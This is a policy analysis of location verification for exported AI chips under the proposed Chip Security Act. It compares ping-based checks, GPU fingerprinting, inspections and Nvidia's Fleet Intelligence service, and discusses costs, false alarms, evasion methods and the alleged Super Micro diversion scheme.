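Supporters of the Chip Security Act usually cite a single figure for precision. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives about 50 miles, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) gives a median of about 60 miles (97 km), which the foundation considers enough to identify the country almost perfectly. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but half of the estimates are worse than the median, and Hanoi is only 140 km from the Chinese border. Precision near Hanoi will depend on local networks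 and landmarks, regardless of the median in Europe.

The closest landmark would be inside the data center. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, US Representative Bill Foster, one of the House bill's sponsors, describes a trusted electronic module that queries the GPUs around it. If a GPU returns a signed reply within 10 microseconds, it must be within 1.5 km of the module. Internet detours no longer matter at that distance, but the GPU has to sign its reply within those 10 microseconds. The result also depends on knowing where the module is, since a smuggler could move it along with the GPUs.

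### What someone has to build

The Foundation for American Innovation describes a small team of data center security specialists who demonstrated ping-based location checks in 2025 on an H100, a widely used chip. They built the prototype in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software, and Transformer reports that its servers ran on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service. Pings are also already used to check that stored data stays in a particular country, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

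The prototype is good evidence that an H100 can take part in delay-based location checks without new hardware. It is much weaker evidence that the checks would work against a hostile owner or across a million chips, and Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. The Foundation for American Innovation hopes that a firmware update could also locate GPUs that Nvidia has already exported, but the current holder would have to install it, and a smuggler has good reason not to.

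A full system needs five things:

- Firmware and software that let the chip answer landmarks automatically.
- A secret key in each chip that its owner can't read or copy.
- A network of landmarks with known positions, accurate clocks and direct connections to local internet providers. IAPS suggests locked racks and servers that can run only the landmark software.
- An up-to-date register of chips, owners and approved places.
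- A process for failures that sets out who contacts the owner, how long the owner has to fix the problem and when an inspector visits.

Nvidia and AMD would do most of the work on the first two. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who used to write firmware at Intel, said he didn't think the update would take Nvidia much work. IAPS estimates that development would cost less than $1 million.

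The landmarks would cost more, between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year according to Avellar and Grunewald. Their estimate assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, Transformer reports. At US prices, the high end would buy about 23 of the B300 servers that smugglers have been sending to China.

IAPS had earlier published a much lower estimate of under $1 million to set up a system and run it for several years. It assumed several dozen landmarks at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Running 50 landmarks would therefore cost $100,000 to $325,000 a year. This estimate is for a system that shows only that chips are not in restricted countries. A few landmarks can do that for all of South America, while parts of East and Southeast Asia might need one for each large city. Renting servers from cloud companies would make it easy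 to start with a few landmarks and add more where the results were too imprecise.

Even the higher estimate looks affordable, but it covers only the network. Somebody would also have to maintain the register and follow up on failures, and data center operators would have to configure their own systems. O'Gara and colleagues list scaling to millions of chips as an open question. Timing shouldn't be the obstacle, because if a million chips each exchanged 20 pings a day with each of five landmarks, the network would average fewer than 1,200 exchanges a second.

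Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but gives a timeline of two to four years. The longer estimate concerns agreements between governments, which could put far more effort into cheating than a typical smuggler. A manufacturer could probably release basic firmware within months, but a system secure enough to withstand a state would take longer.

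### Satellites and network maps

Satellite positioning is an alternative to measuring signal delay, and GPS can be accurate to about 3 meters. But GPS signals are weak and often don't reach chips inside data centers, according to AI Frontiers. The owner would have to install an antenna outside and connect it to the chip, and a dishonest owner could easily interfere with this setup. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, so a transmitter can imitate them. IAPS cites researchers who built a working attack for about $200, and others who steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything.

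Newer satellite services make forgery harder. Europe's Galileo system offers authenticated signals, with signatures that a receiver can check. According to Inside GNSS, Iridium describes its secured signal as 1,000 times stronger than GPS and able to reach inside buildings. Its receiver chip is 8 mm square. But someone could still record a genuine signal in Malaysia and replay it, signature intact, to a receiver in China, making the receiver appear to be in Malaysia. O'Gara and colleagues point out that detecting this may require a secure clock near the chip. They see satellites as a possible supplement where accuracy matters most, such as close to a border.

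Network-topology methods infer a chip's location from information such as its internet address, nearby Wi-Fi networks or cell towers. Phones use these methods to find their position to within 50 to 500 meters in cities. But most AI chips have no antenna for Wi-Fi or cell signals, and the chip's owner controls its network. An owner can route traffic through a computer in another country to change the apparent internet address, or set up radio equipment that imitates local networks. IAPS cites a demonstration of location spoofing that cost less than $120.

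Network data can still supplement a timing result. If a chip appears from its reply times to be in Kuala Lumpur, but its traffic reaches the landmark through a network in Guangzhou, investigators have good reason to ask the owner for an explanation.

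## How reliable location checks are and what they add to inspections

The distance bound rests on physics, but the result is valid only if the chip's key is still secret, the landmarks report accurate measurements, the signal travels no faster than the system assumes, and the chip is online. A stolen key or a compromised landmark is especially dangerous because it can make a diverted chip pass. A chip that goes offline fails the check, which at least gives investigators a reason to look for it.

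### Where a check can go wrong

Anyone with a copy of a chip's key can answer its location checks from an approved location while the chip itself runs in China. A smuggler has the chip in hand and plenty of time to try to extract the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) cites an Nvidia white paper showing that the company did not design its confidential computing mode to withstand advanced physical attacks. Specialist laboratories have instruments that might be able to read a key from the silicon. Each chip would require skilled work, so this method would probably be more practical for a government that wants a few hundred chips than for a smuggler with 10,000. A software flaw that leaked keys would be worse, because an attacker could use it on every affected chip.

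Maarten Bron of Keysight, a maker of test equipment, warned in Semiconductor Engineering that someone who recovered the secrets from decommissioned hardware could in theory give a GPU a false history. Tamper-resistant hardware reduces this risk, and so does a register that rejects keys from retired chips.

Avellar and Grunewald note that an adversary who controls a landmark can also falsify its timings directly. Uncompromised landmarks elsewhere won't necessarily reveal this. Suppose a compromised landmark in Kuala Lumpur reports a 1 ms reply from a chip that is really in Shenzhen. An uncompromised landmark in Singapore records a slow reply, but that is consistent with a chip in Kuala Lumpur on a bad network. The system would be safer if it required fast replies to at least two landmarks run by different organizations.

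In some designs, the chip times signals to measure its own distance from known servers, which creates another vulnerability. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that the owner of a private data center could impersonate those servers, so that the chip wrongly calculates that it is close to them. The remedy is to make the servers also prove their identity cryptographically.

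An unusually fast connection can make a chip look closer than it is if the system assumes ordinary internet routes. Avellar and Grunewald mention dark fiber, spare cable that a company can lease for its own use. The strict bound does not have this weakness. They recommend dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries, which would let more honest owners meet the strict bound.

The easiest way to defeat a check is to prevent it from running. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* acknowledges that a host with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run the test. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS would periodically ask exporters or end users to start the checks, which would give a dishonest holder another chance to delay.

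Diversion in transit also goes unseen until the chips miss the deadline for their first report.

Mark Tehranipoor, a University of Florida professor and co-founder of the security company Caspia Technologies, describes a different check in Semiconductor Engineering, in which neighboring machines ping one another and detect if one disappears. This could reveal that someone had removed a few servers from a working data center, but it wouldn't help with a shipment that never reached one.

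### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel propose recognizing a GPU by its physical traits, which would leave no stored key to steal. Manufacturing leaves small differences between GPUs of the same model, and some of these differences affect how the chips run. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to read and increase a shared counter. It records the order in which they reach it, which varies between GPUs, as a fingerprint.

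If a chip had only one fixed fingerprint, its holder could cheat by saving the answer and sending it again after moving the chip. The program therefore takes a seed, a number that determines which parts of the GPU race and how long they wait. Each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A server would later send the chip one of those seeds, compare the answer with the record and time the reply. The server would use each seed only once per chip.

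The main test covered 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the registered record and the other two as later checks. A single check identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used both checks and kept the closer match, they identified the right GPU every time (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%).

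The 100% figure is good evidence that GPUs of the same model differ in ways that software can measure. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also reports 100% accuracy for its fingerprints, but that test distinguished two GPUs of different models, which is easier.

However, neither result shows that fingerprints would work across a national export program. Picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of a million, where some chips may be nearly identical. Even the 1.5% error rate at the edge of the confidence interval would mean 1,500 misidentified chips a day in a fleet of 100,000 checked daily. The tests also covered only registered GPUs, while a real system would have to reject unregistered GPUs and computers that imitate a GPU's answers. Tee and Happel say that establishing this kind of security would probably take several rounds of attempted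 attacks. They also list as an open question whether the fingerprints would stay stable through transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use.

Combining the fingerprint with a distance measurement is harder still. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, and each millisecond of uncertainty about that time adds 150 km to the strict bound. If a holder could run the program 1% faster than the verifier thought possible, the 29 ms saved could hide a move of 4,350 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shanghai. To keep this error below 150 km, the verifier would have to know the fastest possible run time to about one part in 3,000. Tee and Happel recognize the problem, but they tested only identification, not location.

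Registration would also take a lot of computing time. Daily checks for five years would use up 1,825 seeds, and with eight runs per seed, as in the test, the manufacturer would spend nearly 12 hours fingerprinting each chip before shipping it. Registering chips already abroad would require their holders' cooperation. Fingerprints are still far from replacing keys in a timed exchange. For now, they look more promising as a second test of identity, for example when an inspector suspects that a machine is answering with a stolen key.

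### A hundred alarms a day

Even if only 0.1% of compliant chips fail a daily check, a fleet of 100,000 chips will produce about 100 false alarms a day, or about 36,500 a year. Keeping the rate this low would require good networks and well-placed landmarks.

The likelihood that an alarm is real depends on how many chips have been smuggled. Suppose smugglers have taken 20 of the 100,000 chips and all 20 fail the check. The day's list then has about 120 chips, and only one in six is missing. If smugglers have taken 2,000, about 95% of the alarms are real. Investigators won't know in advance which situation they are in, so a failed check can't by itself justify a penalty. A system that switched off every chip that failed would disable about 100 lawful chips a day.

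At 100 false alarms a day, sending an inspector after each one would be impossible, and even a one-hour inquiry into each would occupy about 13 people full time. The first response therefore has to be automatic, and a grace period can filter out most false alarms. If one in 20 lasts longer than three days, waiting that long reduces the number to about five a day.

Investigators would also do better to look at groups of alarms than at single chips. A power failure at a site with 5,000 GPUs produces 5,000 alarms with one cause, which a phone call and a check of the local grid may explain. If forty chips belonging to one reseller stop replying in the same week, they deserve more attention, even though they would hardly change the daily number of alarms.

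Asking the owner for an explanation will resolve most of the remaining cases. But a complicit owner will have an explanation ready, such as that the machines are in storage, and someone will then have to inspect them in person.

### The dummy servers

Inspectors can be deceived too, as the Super Micro case shows. Prosecutors in New York filed an indictment on March 17, 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment charges Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

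The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants and the company's executives prepared false records naming the company as the end user. The servers allegedly often went from the United States through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

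The manufacturer's compliance team wanted to see the servers where the buyer said it was storing them. Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas, some in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's August 2025 audit. Some of the same replicas were there again when the Commerce Department inspected. Before that visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers while surveillance cameras recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

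In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. Sun staged dummy servers for the Commerce inspection in December 2025, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty, with a trial date of November 2, and that Chang was still a fugitive when Sun pleaded guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant and denies knowing about the scheme.

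Avellar and Grunewald recommend examining the labels for tampering, checking that the equipment works and comparing visitors' credentials with a list sent in advance. They also suggest a stronger test that borrows from location attestation, in which the inspector would first check serial numbers and then have selected chips turned on to sign a challenge.

Remote checks alone wouldn't necessarily have exposed the alleged scheme, because the buyer said it was storing the servers, and a stored chip sends no reports wherever it is. A deadline for the first report could have helped expose it. With a 90-day limit, servers that arrived in mid-May 2025 would have had to report by mid-August, the same month as the manufacturer's audit, unless the buyer had obtained an extension.

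Inspections can't catch much if they rarely happen. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that in-person checks of exported chips "don't really happen". Nvidia does some checks itself, and Hardwareluxx's *KI-Chip-Exporte* reports that the company will continue on-site checks after delivery alongside its location software.

### Visits, cameras and returned chips

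Avellar and Grunewald compared methods of checking where a chip ends up. They rated each method's effectiveness with three kinds of adversary in mind: state-linked buyers with ample resources, companies that buy through intermediaries, and brokers set up to supply barred customers. A method rated "high" is difficult for any of them to evade. A sophisticated adversary could get around a method rated "medium", and a moderately resourced one could defeat a method rated "low".

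| Method | Effectiveness | Current use | Access to the owner's site or systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Low | Similar checks exist | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | High | Established | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Similar checks exist | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Similar checks exist | Relatively invasive |
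| Random return requests | High | New to export controls | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location checks | High | New to export controls | Not invasive |

The researchers based these ratings on judgment, not tests. The high rating for delay-based checks seems generous, since a state-linked buyer might extract keys, lease a fast connection or compromise a landmark. The rating fits a well-built system better than the prototype. Inspections deserve a high rating only if the inspector does more than read labels.

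An inspector also needs to know which chips should be on site. BIS has export filings, but these show what an exporter has shipped, which may differ from what is there now. The inventory logs of Data Center Validated End Users were a better model, but BIS abolished that category of approval in its November 2026 rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Without such logs, an inspector can still tell that a building is too small to hold 10,000 GPUs, but may miss that 500 are gone.

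Video checks save the cost of travel. One version uses fixed cameras that film the equipment and one another, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to monitor nuclear material. In the other, employees carry a camera around the data center while an auditor tells them where to go. The main worry is that AI could generate convincing live video of a data center that doesn't exist. Auditors can make this harder by using cameras whose identity can be verified cryptographically and by asking for unexpected actions, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code. But a real camera could still be filming a well-made replica of a server.

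Avellar and Grunewald cite the IAEA's history as a warning. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the agency relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. It later began using a wider range of information about each country. For AI chips, a camera in a declared data center can't record servers that went somewhere else, so officials also need sales and shipping records.

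To make random return requests, BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. It could lend the owners replacements from a reserve stock. The offices would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a replica or a chip with a swapped serial number, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

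Supporters of recalling chips for inspection argue that owners would hardly notice the extra work because data centers already replace faulty GPUs. A study at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year among 1,056 GPUs. A program that added only a little to that rate would check very few chips. If return requests increased replacements by a tenth, BIS would recall about one chip in 2,200 each year. The chance of selecting at least one chip from a diverted batch of 200 would be about 9% a year. For a batch of 10,000, it would be about 99%. Return requests could therefore catch the largest diversions with little disruption, but catching smaller ones would require recalling many more chips.

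### Detections per dollar

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, considers five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, network topology and pings. The researchers judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria, Feldgoise told Tavenner. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies choose any method that meets all four criteria.

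CSET and the IAPS researchers agree that video is weak evidence but seem to disagree about returned chips. Mail-in inspections fail CSET's test, while Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly as a visit. CSET's caution seems justified if staff check only serial numbers, since a forged label could fool them at an embassy as easily as at a warehouse. Meeting the return deadline doesn't prove where a chip was kept either, because a plane can carry it from southern China to Malaysia in a few hours. Having each returned chip sign a challenge would solve the problem of forged labels, but it would not prove where the chip had been two days earlier.

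The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that had passed, modeling how much each would cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

This result is plausible because the costs of location checks and inspections grow differently. If a landmark network costs $12.5 million a year, the top of the IAPS range, and covers a million chips, the cost is $12.50 per chip per year, or three to four cents per check if each chip is checked daily. Inspectors can examine many chips on one visit, but each repeat check of the site requires another paid visit.

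A large number of scenarios can make a result sound more certain than it is. Running a model with many different inputs shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one value, but it can't correct an assumption that all the scenarios share, or show that the range of inputs included the real values. Detection rates are especially hard to estimate because nobody knows how many diversions inspectors miss, and pings have little track record against smugglers who are trying to defeat them.

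A model's results also depend on what it counts as a detection. A ping only puts a diverted chip on a list that also includes false alarms, and somebody has to pay to sort through that list. If resolving each of the 36,500 yearly false alarms in the earlier example cost $100, the total would be $3.65 million, more than the $2.5 million low estimate for the landmark network. A comparison that left out this work would understate the cost of pings.

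Feldgoise said pings are cheaper but have serious limitations, and CSET would keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. He doesn't expect any enforcement system to stop smuggling completely. The aim is to find and disrupt large smuggling rings. Location checks would help by producing leads and forcing smugglers to spend money on evasion. This might make some smugglers give up, but he thinks the size of that effect can't be known.

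### Who is using the chip

Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, thinks tracking chips' location focuses on the wrong information. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running a US company's regional cloud service or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. Hoefer would rather the government monitor who buys chips, how they use them and whether they pose a diversion risk, and check resellers and cloud companies more closely.

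Hoefer also argues that honest US companies would pay for the system and deal with its false positives, while skilled smugglers would avoid it. The Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet made a similar complaint about cost. Transformer reports that the two industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the Chip Security Act's "burdensome" requirements and called for a technical feasibility review first.

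Some of Hoefer's technical objections no longer hold up well. He wrote in May 2025, before the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own system, that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale. He also said people could easily route location pings through proxy networks, but a proxy that disguises an internet address still can't make a signed reply arrive sooner.

His point about users matters more, though, now that the November 2026 rule also restricts remote computing. Holland & Knight explain that the limit depends on where a data center's customers, or their ultimate parent companies, are headquartered, which no location check can reveal.

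Evidence of how chips were used can be just as incomplete without evidence of where they were. A group called UnemploymentLabs examined the published weights of Chinese AI models (the numbers a model learns in training) and found traces of the type of chip that had initialized them. This technique identifies a family of chips from a finished model. It is also called GPU fingerprinting but is unrelated to Tee and Happel's method. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* describes strong evidence that developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips to train several models, including DeepSeek V4. But the weights don't show whether those chips were in China or in a foreign data center that rented them out.

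Supporters of location checks reply that a lead is useful even if it doesn't prove a violation. AI Frontiers explains that the checks would help regulators spot suspicious activity and decide where to use their limited resources. An agency with few inspectors benefits from knowing which ten of 1,000 sites to visit, even if inspectors find no violations at five of them. This is a good answer to the complaint that location isn't proof, but for rented chips, officials still need the customer checks that Hoefer recommends.

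A discovery in October 2026 shows how such a lead might work. The security company Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet. Lava warned that a proxy could make hardware elsewhere appear to be in China and that the finding did not establish an export violation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). But the software exposed each GPU's unique identifier. If sales records connect those identifiers to a buyer, investigators can ask that buyer to produce the GPUs, turn them on and have them sign a challenge.

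## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the system already in use

Nvidia already collects GPU identifiers and a location for each server from customers who run its Fleet Intelligence software. It built the service mainly to help data centers spot faults and idle machines. The service covers about 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Most of their owners probably signed up by choice, so they aren't the customers most likely to be hiding something.

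### What the customer installs

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on every server that contains GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, an administrator downloads the agent, creates an enrollment token that lets the server join the customer's account, and runs a command that connects the agent to Nvidia. The server should appear in the customer's online inventory within about five minutes.

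Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent gathers. It includes details about the machine, such as each GPU's serial number and the server's internet addresses and software versions. The agent sends these details once, then again if they change. It also regularly sends readings on each GPU's condition and activity.

The agent records activity in detail, separately tracking several uses of the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Nvidia says one reading helps analyze models running in a compressed form, while another is relevant to scientific computing. With the readings on traffic between GPUs, an analyst could probably guess fairly well whether a cluster was training a large model. The analyst wouldn't see the model itself, since Nvidia says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data.

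All of this goes to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the customer can view it on a dashboard or download an inventory report. Since version 1.5, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation, customers have been able to request a copy of the report that Nvidia has digitally signed. A signed report would be an obvious document to give a BIS auditor. The signature would show that nobody had altered the report since Nvidia issued it, but the report could still give a wrong location or omit a server that the customer never enrolled.

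The agent is read-only, so it can't change the server's settings or disable a GPU. Outsiders can check what the agent does, because Nvidia publishes its code under an open-source license.

That license also lets owners modify the code, and they control the servers it runs on, so a dishonest owner could make the agent report a false serial number or internet address. The owner couldn't use the agent to falsify the attestation that Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs sign themselves, because the agent can only pass it on. Version 1.4 extended monitoring to older chips that the service had rejected, including the A100 and L40, but Nvidia doesn't mention attestation for them in the release notes. For those chips, as for the H100, an auditor would have to trust whatever serial number the software reported.

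### Where the location comes from

Nvidia's *Get detailed node information*, a reference page for programmers, shows that each server's record can contain a city, a country and a pair of coordinates. The record has no field for a margin of error, and the page doesn't explain how the service works out the location.

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) said the software could indicate which country a chip was in and would use the GPU's confidential computing features. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a combination of server telemetry and communications latency, or signal delay. Nvidia's list of collected data doesn't include signal delay, but its servers could still measure it by timing the replies at their own end.

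The service could instead look up the server's public internet address in a geographic database. This would be good enough for a maintenance dashboard, but internet addresses are easy to disguise. Until Nvidia says which method it uses, outsiders can't tell whether the location could be faked.

Even a timing measurement would be weak evidence of location if the timed reply didn't carry the GPU's signature. In the published record, the attestation results cover the nonce, the chip's identity and its firmware, while the location is in a separate field. A passing result therefore shows that a genuine GPU replied, but not that the GPU is in the city listed in the record.

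The record also contains a "compute zone", a site label that Nvidia's *Inventory* documentation tells customers to supply when they enroll a server. A smuggler could label a server in Shenzhen as being in Johor, Malaysia, so an auditor should treat the label as the customer's claim. The label could still be useful if it conflicted with the location the service estimated.

Missing servers are a harder problem. The service records when each agent last reported, and customers can have it automatically remove machines that have been offline for a set period. It logs these removals and still lists the machines in inventory reports. This is sensible for maintenance, but an export audit would also need a grace period that the customer can't change.

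Nvidia is well placed to find GPUs that it sold directly but that never enrolled, by comparing the inventory with its own shipping records, provided the serial numbers are right. Version 1.3 fixed a bug that produced duplicate serial numbers for Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. A bug like that could make chips appear to be missing during an audit.

### From optional to required

In December 2025, Nvidia described the software as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to take part. Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026.

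The first reported requirement applied only in Southeast Asia, where cloud companies must enroll in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for all non-US neoclouds, cloud companies that specialize in AI computing. The stated purpose was to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

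| Stage | Who has to use it | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 launch announcement | Nobody | None |
| Partner rule, 2026 | Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking partner status | No official endorsement or preferred access to chips |
| November 30, 2026 announcement | Non-US neoclouds | Not announced |

Some companies may welcome the requirement if it makes exports easier. Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. He complained that the new BIS license rules add another layer of compliance for honest customers who have already passed screening. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped get its customers approved. Nvidia did not say in its announcement that BIS will give applicants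 credit for using it.

### What Nvidia has not disclosed

Nvidia hasn't given a start date or said exactly how it will check location during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company also hasn't announced any penalties or enforcement procedures. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to the customer, which would matter a lot to a cloud company that wants to expand but very little to a shell company set up for a single purchase.

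It also isn't clear exactly whom the requirement covers. A "non-US neocloud" could be a company with foreign owners or one with data centers abroad, and an American company's site in Malaysia would count only under the second definition. It's unclear, too, whether a telecom company that rents out GPUs as a sideline would count, or whether customers must enroll chips they already own.

It's also unclear how long the data would be kept. The user guide for version 1.1, which predates the November announcement, gives a default of 365 days and lets the customer change it. If neoclouds keep that control, a dishonest one could choose a short period to erase the history an auditor needs. Honest customers might worry instead that their data will be kept too long, since Nvidia hasn't said how long it or BIS would keep copies made for an audit. Nvidia also hasn't said whether BIS would receive the readings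 on how customers use their GPUs.

Even Nvidia's own access to the data is somewhat unclear. Before the November announcement, Tom's Hardware reported that the company did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. Yet the node record includes location, and the agent reports to servers that Nvidia runs. Both could be true if some customers can withhold their location, or if Nvidia stores the data without routinely looking at it. Until Nvidia clarifies this, no one can say who is responsible for noticing a GPU in the wrong country.

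### Whether chipmakers could comply with the bill

The chip industry and the sponsors of the Chip Security Act disagree about whether the bill's requirements are feasible. In a March 2026 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association called them untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia had privately assured him it could comply. Nvidia did not confirm this. As a sponsor, Foster wants the bill to look practical, and any private assurance may have come with conditions that he didn't mention.

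Nvidia's own actions are better evidence. Reuters reported that the company was privately demonstrating location software three months before the association sent its letter. By the end of November 2026, Nvidia was confident enough in Fleet Intelligence to require it for government audits. It seems clear that Nvidia can collect identities and approximate locations from many GPUs when their owners cooperate, so calling basic location reporting "untested" is hard to defend.

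The association could still be right about a more demanding standard. Fleet Intelligence's published design doesn't show that Nvidia could locate a chip whose owner controls the server and wants to deceive the company. Nvidia's experience doesn't establish how easily AMD or a smaller chip designer could build something similar. The bill's feasibility therefore depends on how accurate Commerce would require the checks to be and how much cheating they would have to withstand.

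Independent engineers could answer part of this question by enrolling some GPUs, moving them to another country and trying to make them appear not to have moved. The number of GPUs covered can't replace this test because it measures only how widely customers have installed the software.

### A contract instead of a statute

The November requirement is a condition that Nvidia sets for its customers. Congress hasn't passed a law on chip location, so no such law limits what Nvidia may collect or how it may use the results. The Chip Security Act wouldn't necessarily change this. For example, if the Act stopped the Commerce Department from demanding data on how customers use their GPUs, Nvidia could still ask for that data in a sales contract, unless the Act also restricted companies. Nvidia would remain subject to more general laws, such as competition law and the data protection rules of a customer's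 country.

A contract is also easier for smugglers to escape than export controls, because it binds only the companies that agree to it. Each company in the resale chain would have to pass the requirement on to the next buyer, and if the last buyer is a shell company that disappears, Nvidia has nobody to enforce the contract against. Export controls can apply even to a buyer who never dealt with Nvidia, and breaking them can be a crime.

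BIS could require the use of Fleet Intelligence as a condition of an export license, much as it required independent testing for sales of the H200. A company that turned the software off would then violate both its license and its contract. But Nvidia would still own the software and could change how it worked unless BIS specified the details.

Nvidia can change a lot about Fleet Intelligence without anyone else's agreement. It chooses which customers to cover, and its release notes already go up to version 1.9. Most changes are routine, such as clearer charts and bug fixes. A few affect what an auditor could obtain, including the signed reports and a version 1.6 update that let customers' own programs retrieve all the service's data.

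Nvidia's general cloud terms give some idea of how much freedom it normally keeps, though it is unclear whether they govern Fleet Intelligence. The September 2025 version lets Nvidia change or remove features and withdraw a free service at any time. Nvidia promises to try to warn paying subscribers about material changes, but Fleet Intelligence is free. The terms also allow Nvidia to report a customer's activities to regulators. It may disclose confidential information in response to a valid court or government order, but must notify the customer before complying unless something prevents it.

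If Nvidia made the agent collect something new, the change should appear in the public code, where a customer or researcher could find it. But outsiders couldn't see Nvidia storing the data for longer, analyzing old readings for a new purpose or giving another government agency access, because Nvidia could do all of this on its own servers. The general terms also require customers to get Nvidia's permission before testing the cloud service's security, and again before disclosing the results.

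Nvidia is hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to its chief executive and board, which may improve supervision inside the company. Customers would see changes to their own contracts, but a neocloud waiting for its next shipment of GPUs has good reason not to complain publicly. Congress might learn of a change only if Nvidia, BIS, or a customer willing to take that risk disclosed it.

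## The argument that law can keep location checks narrow

Nvidia can change Fleet Intelligence whenever it likes, but only Congress can change a statute. Supporters of the Chip Security Act therefore expect the law to hold location checks to one purpose. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, makes this case in a reply to the bill's critics. Broken into steps, the argument is:

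1. Location checks serve a narrow purpose: finding chips that smugglers have taken to countries such as China.
2. The Act fixes the products covered, the mechanisms allowed and the purpose they serve.
3. The Commerce Department can act only within those terms.
4. Anyone who wanted to widen the checks would have to do so publicly, so companies, courts and Congress could resist.

The Action Fund argues directly for the narrow purpose and the fixed terms. It summarizes the Act as verifying "where chips are, not what they compute". It says less about how the law would restrain Commerce, beyond noting that the department's reports to Congress would be unclassified.

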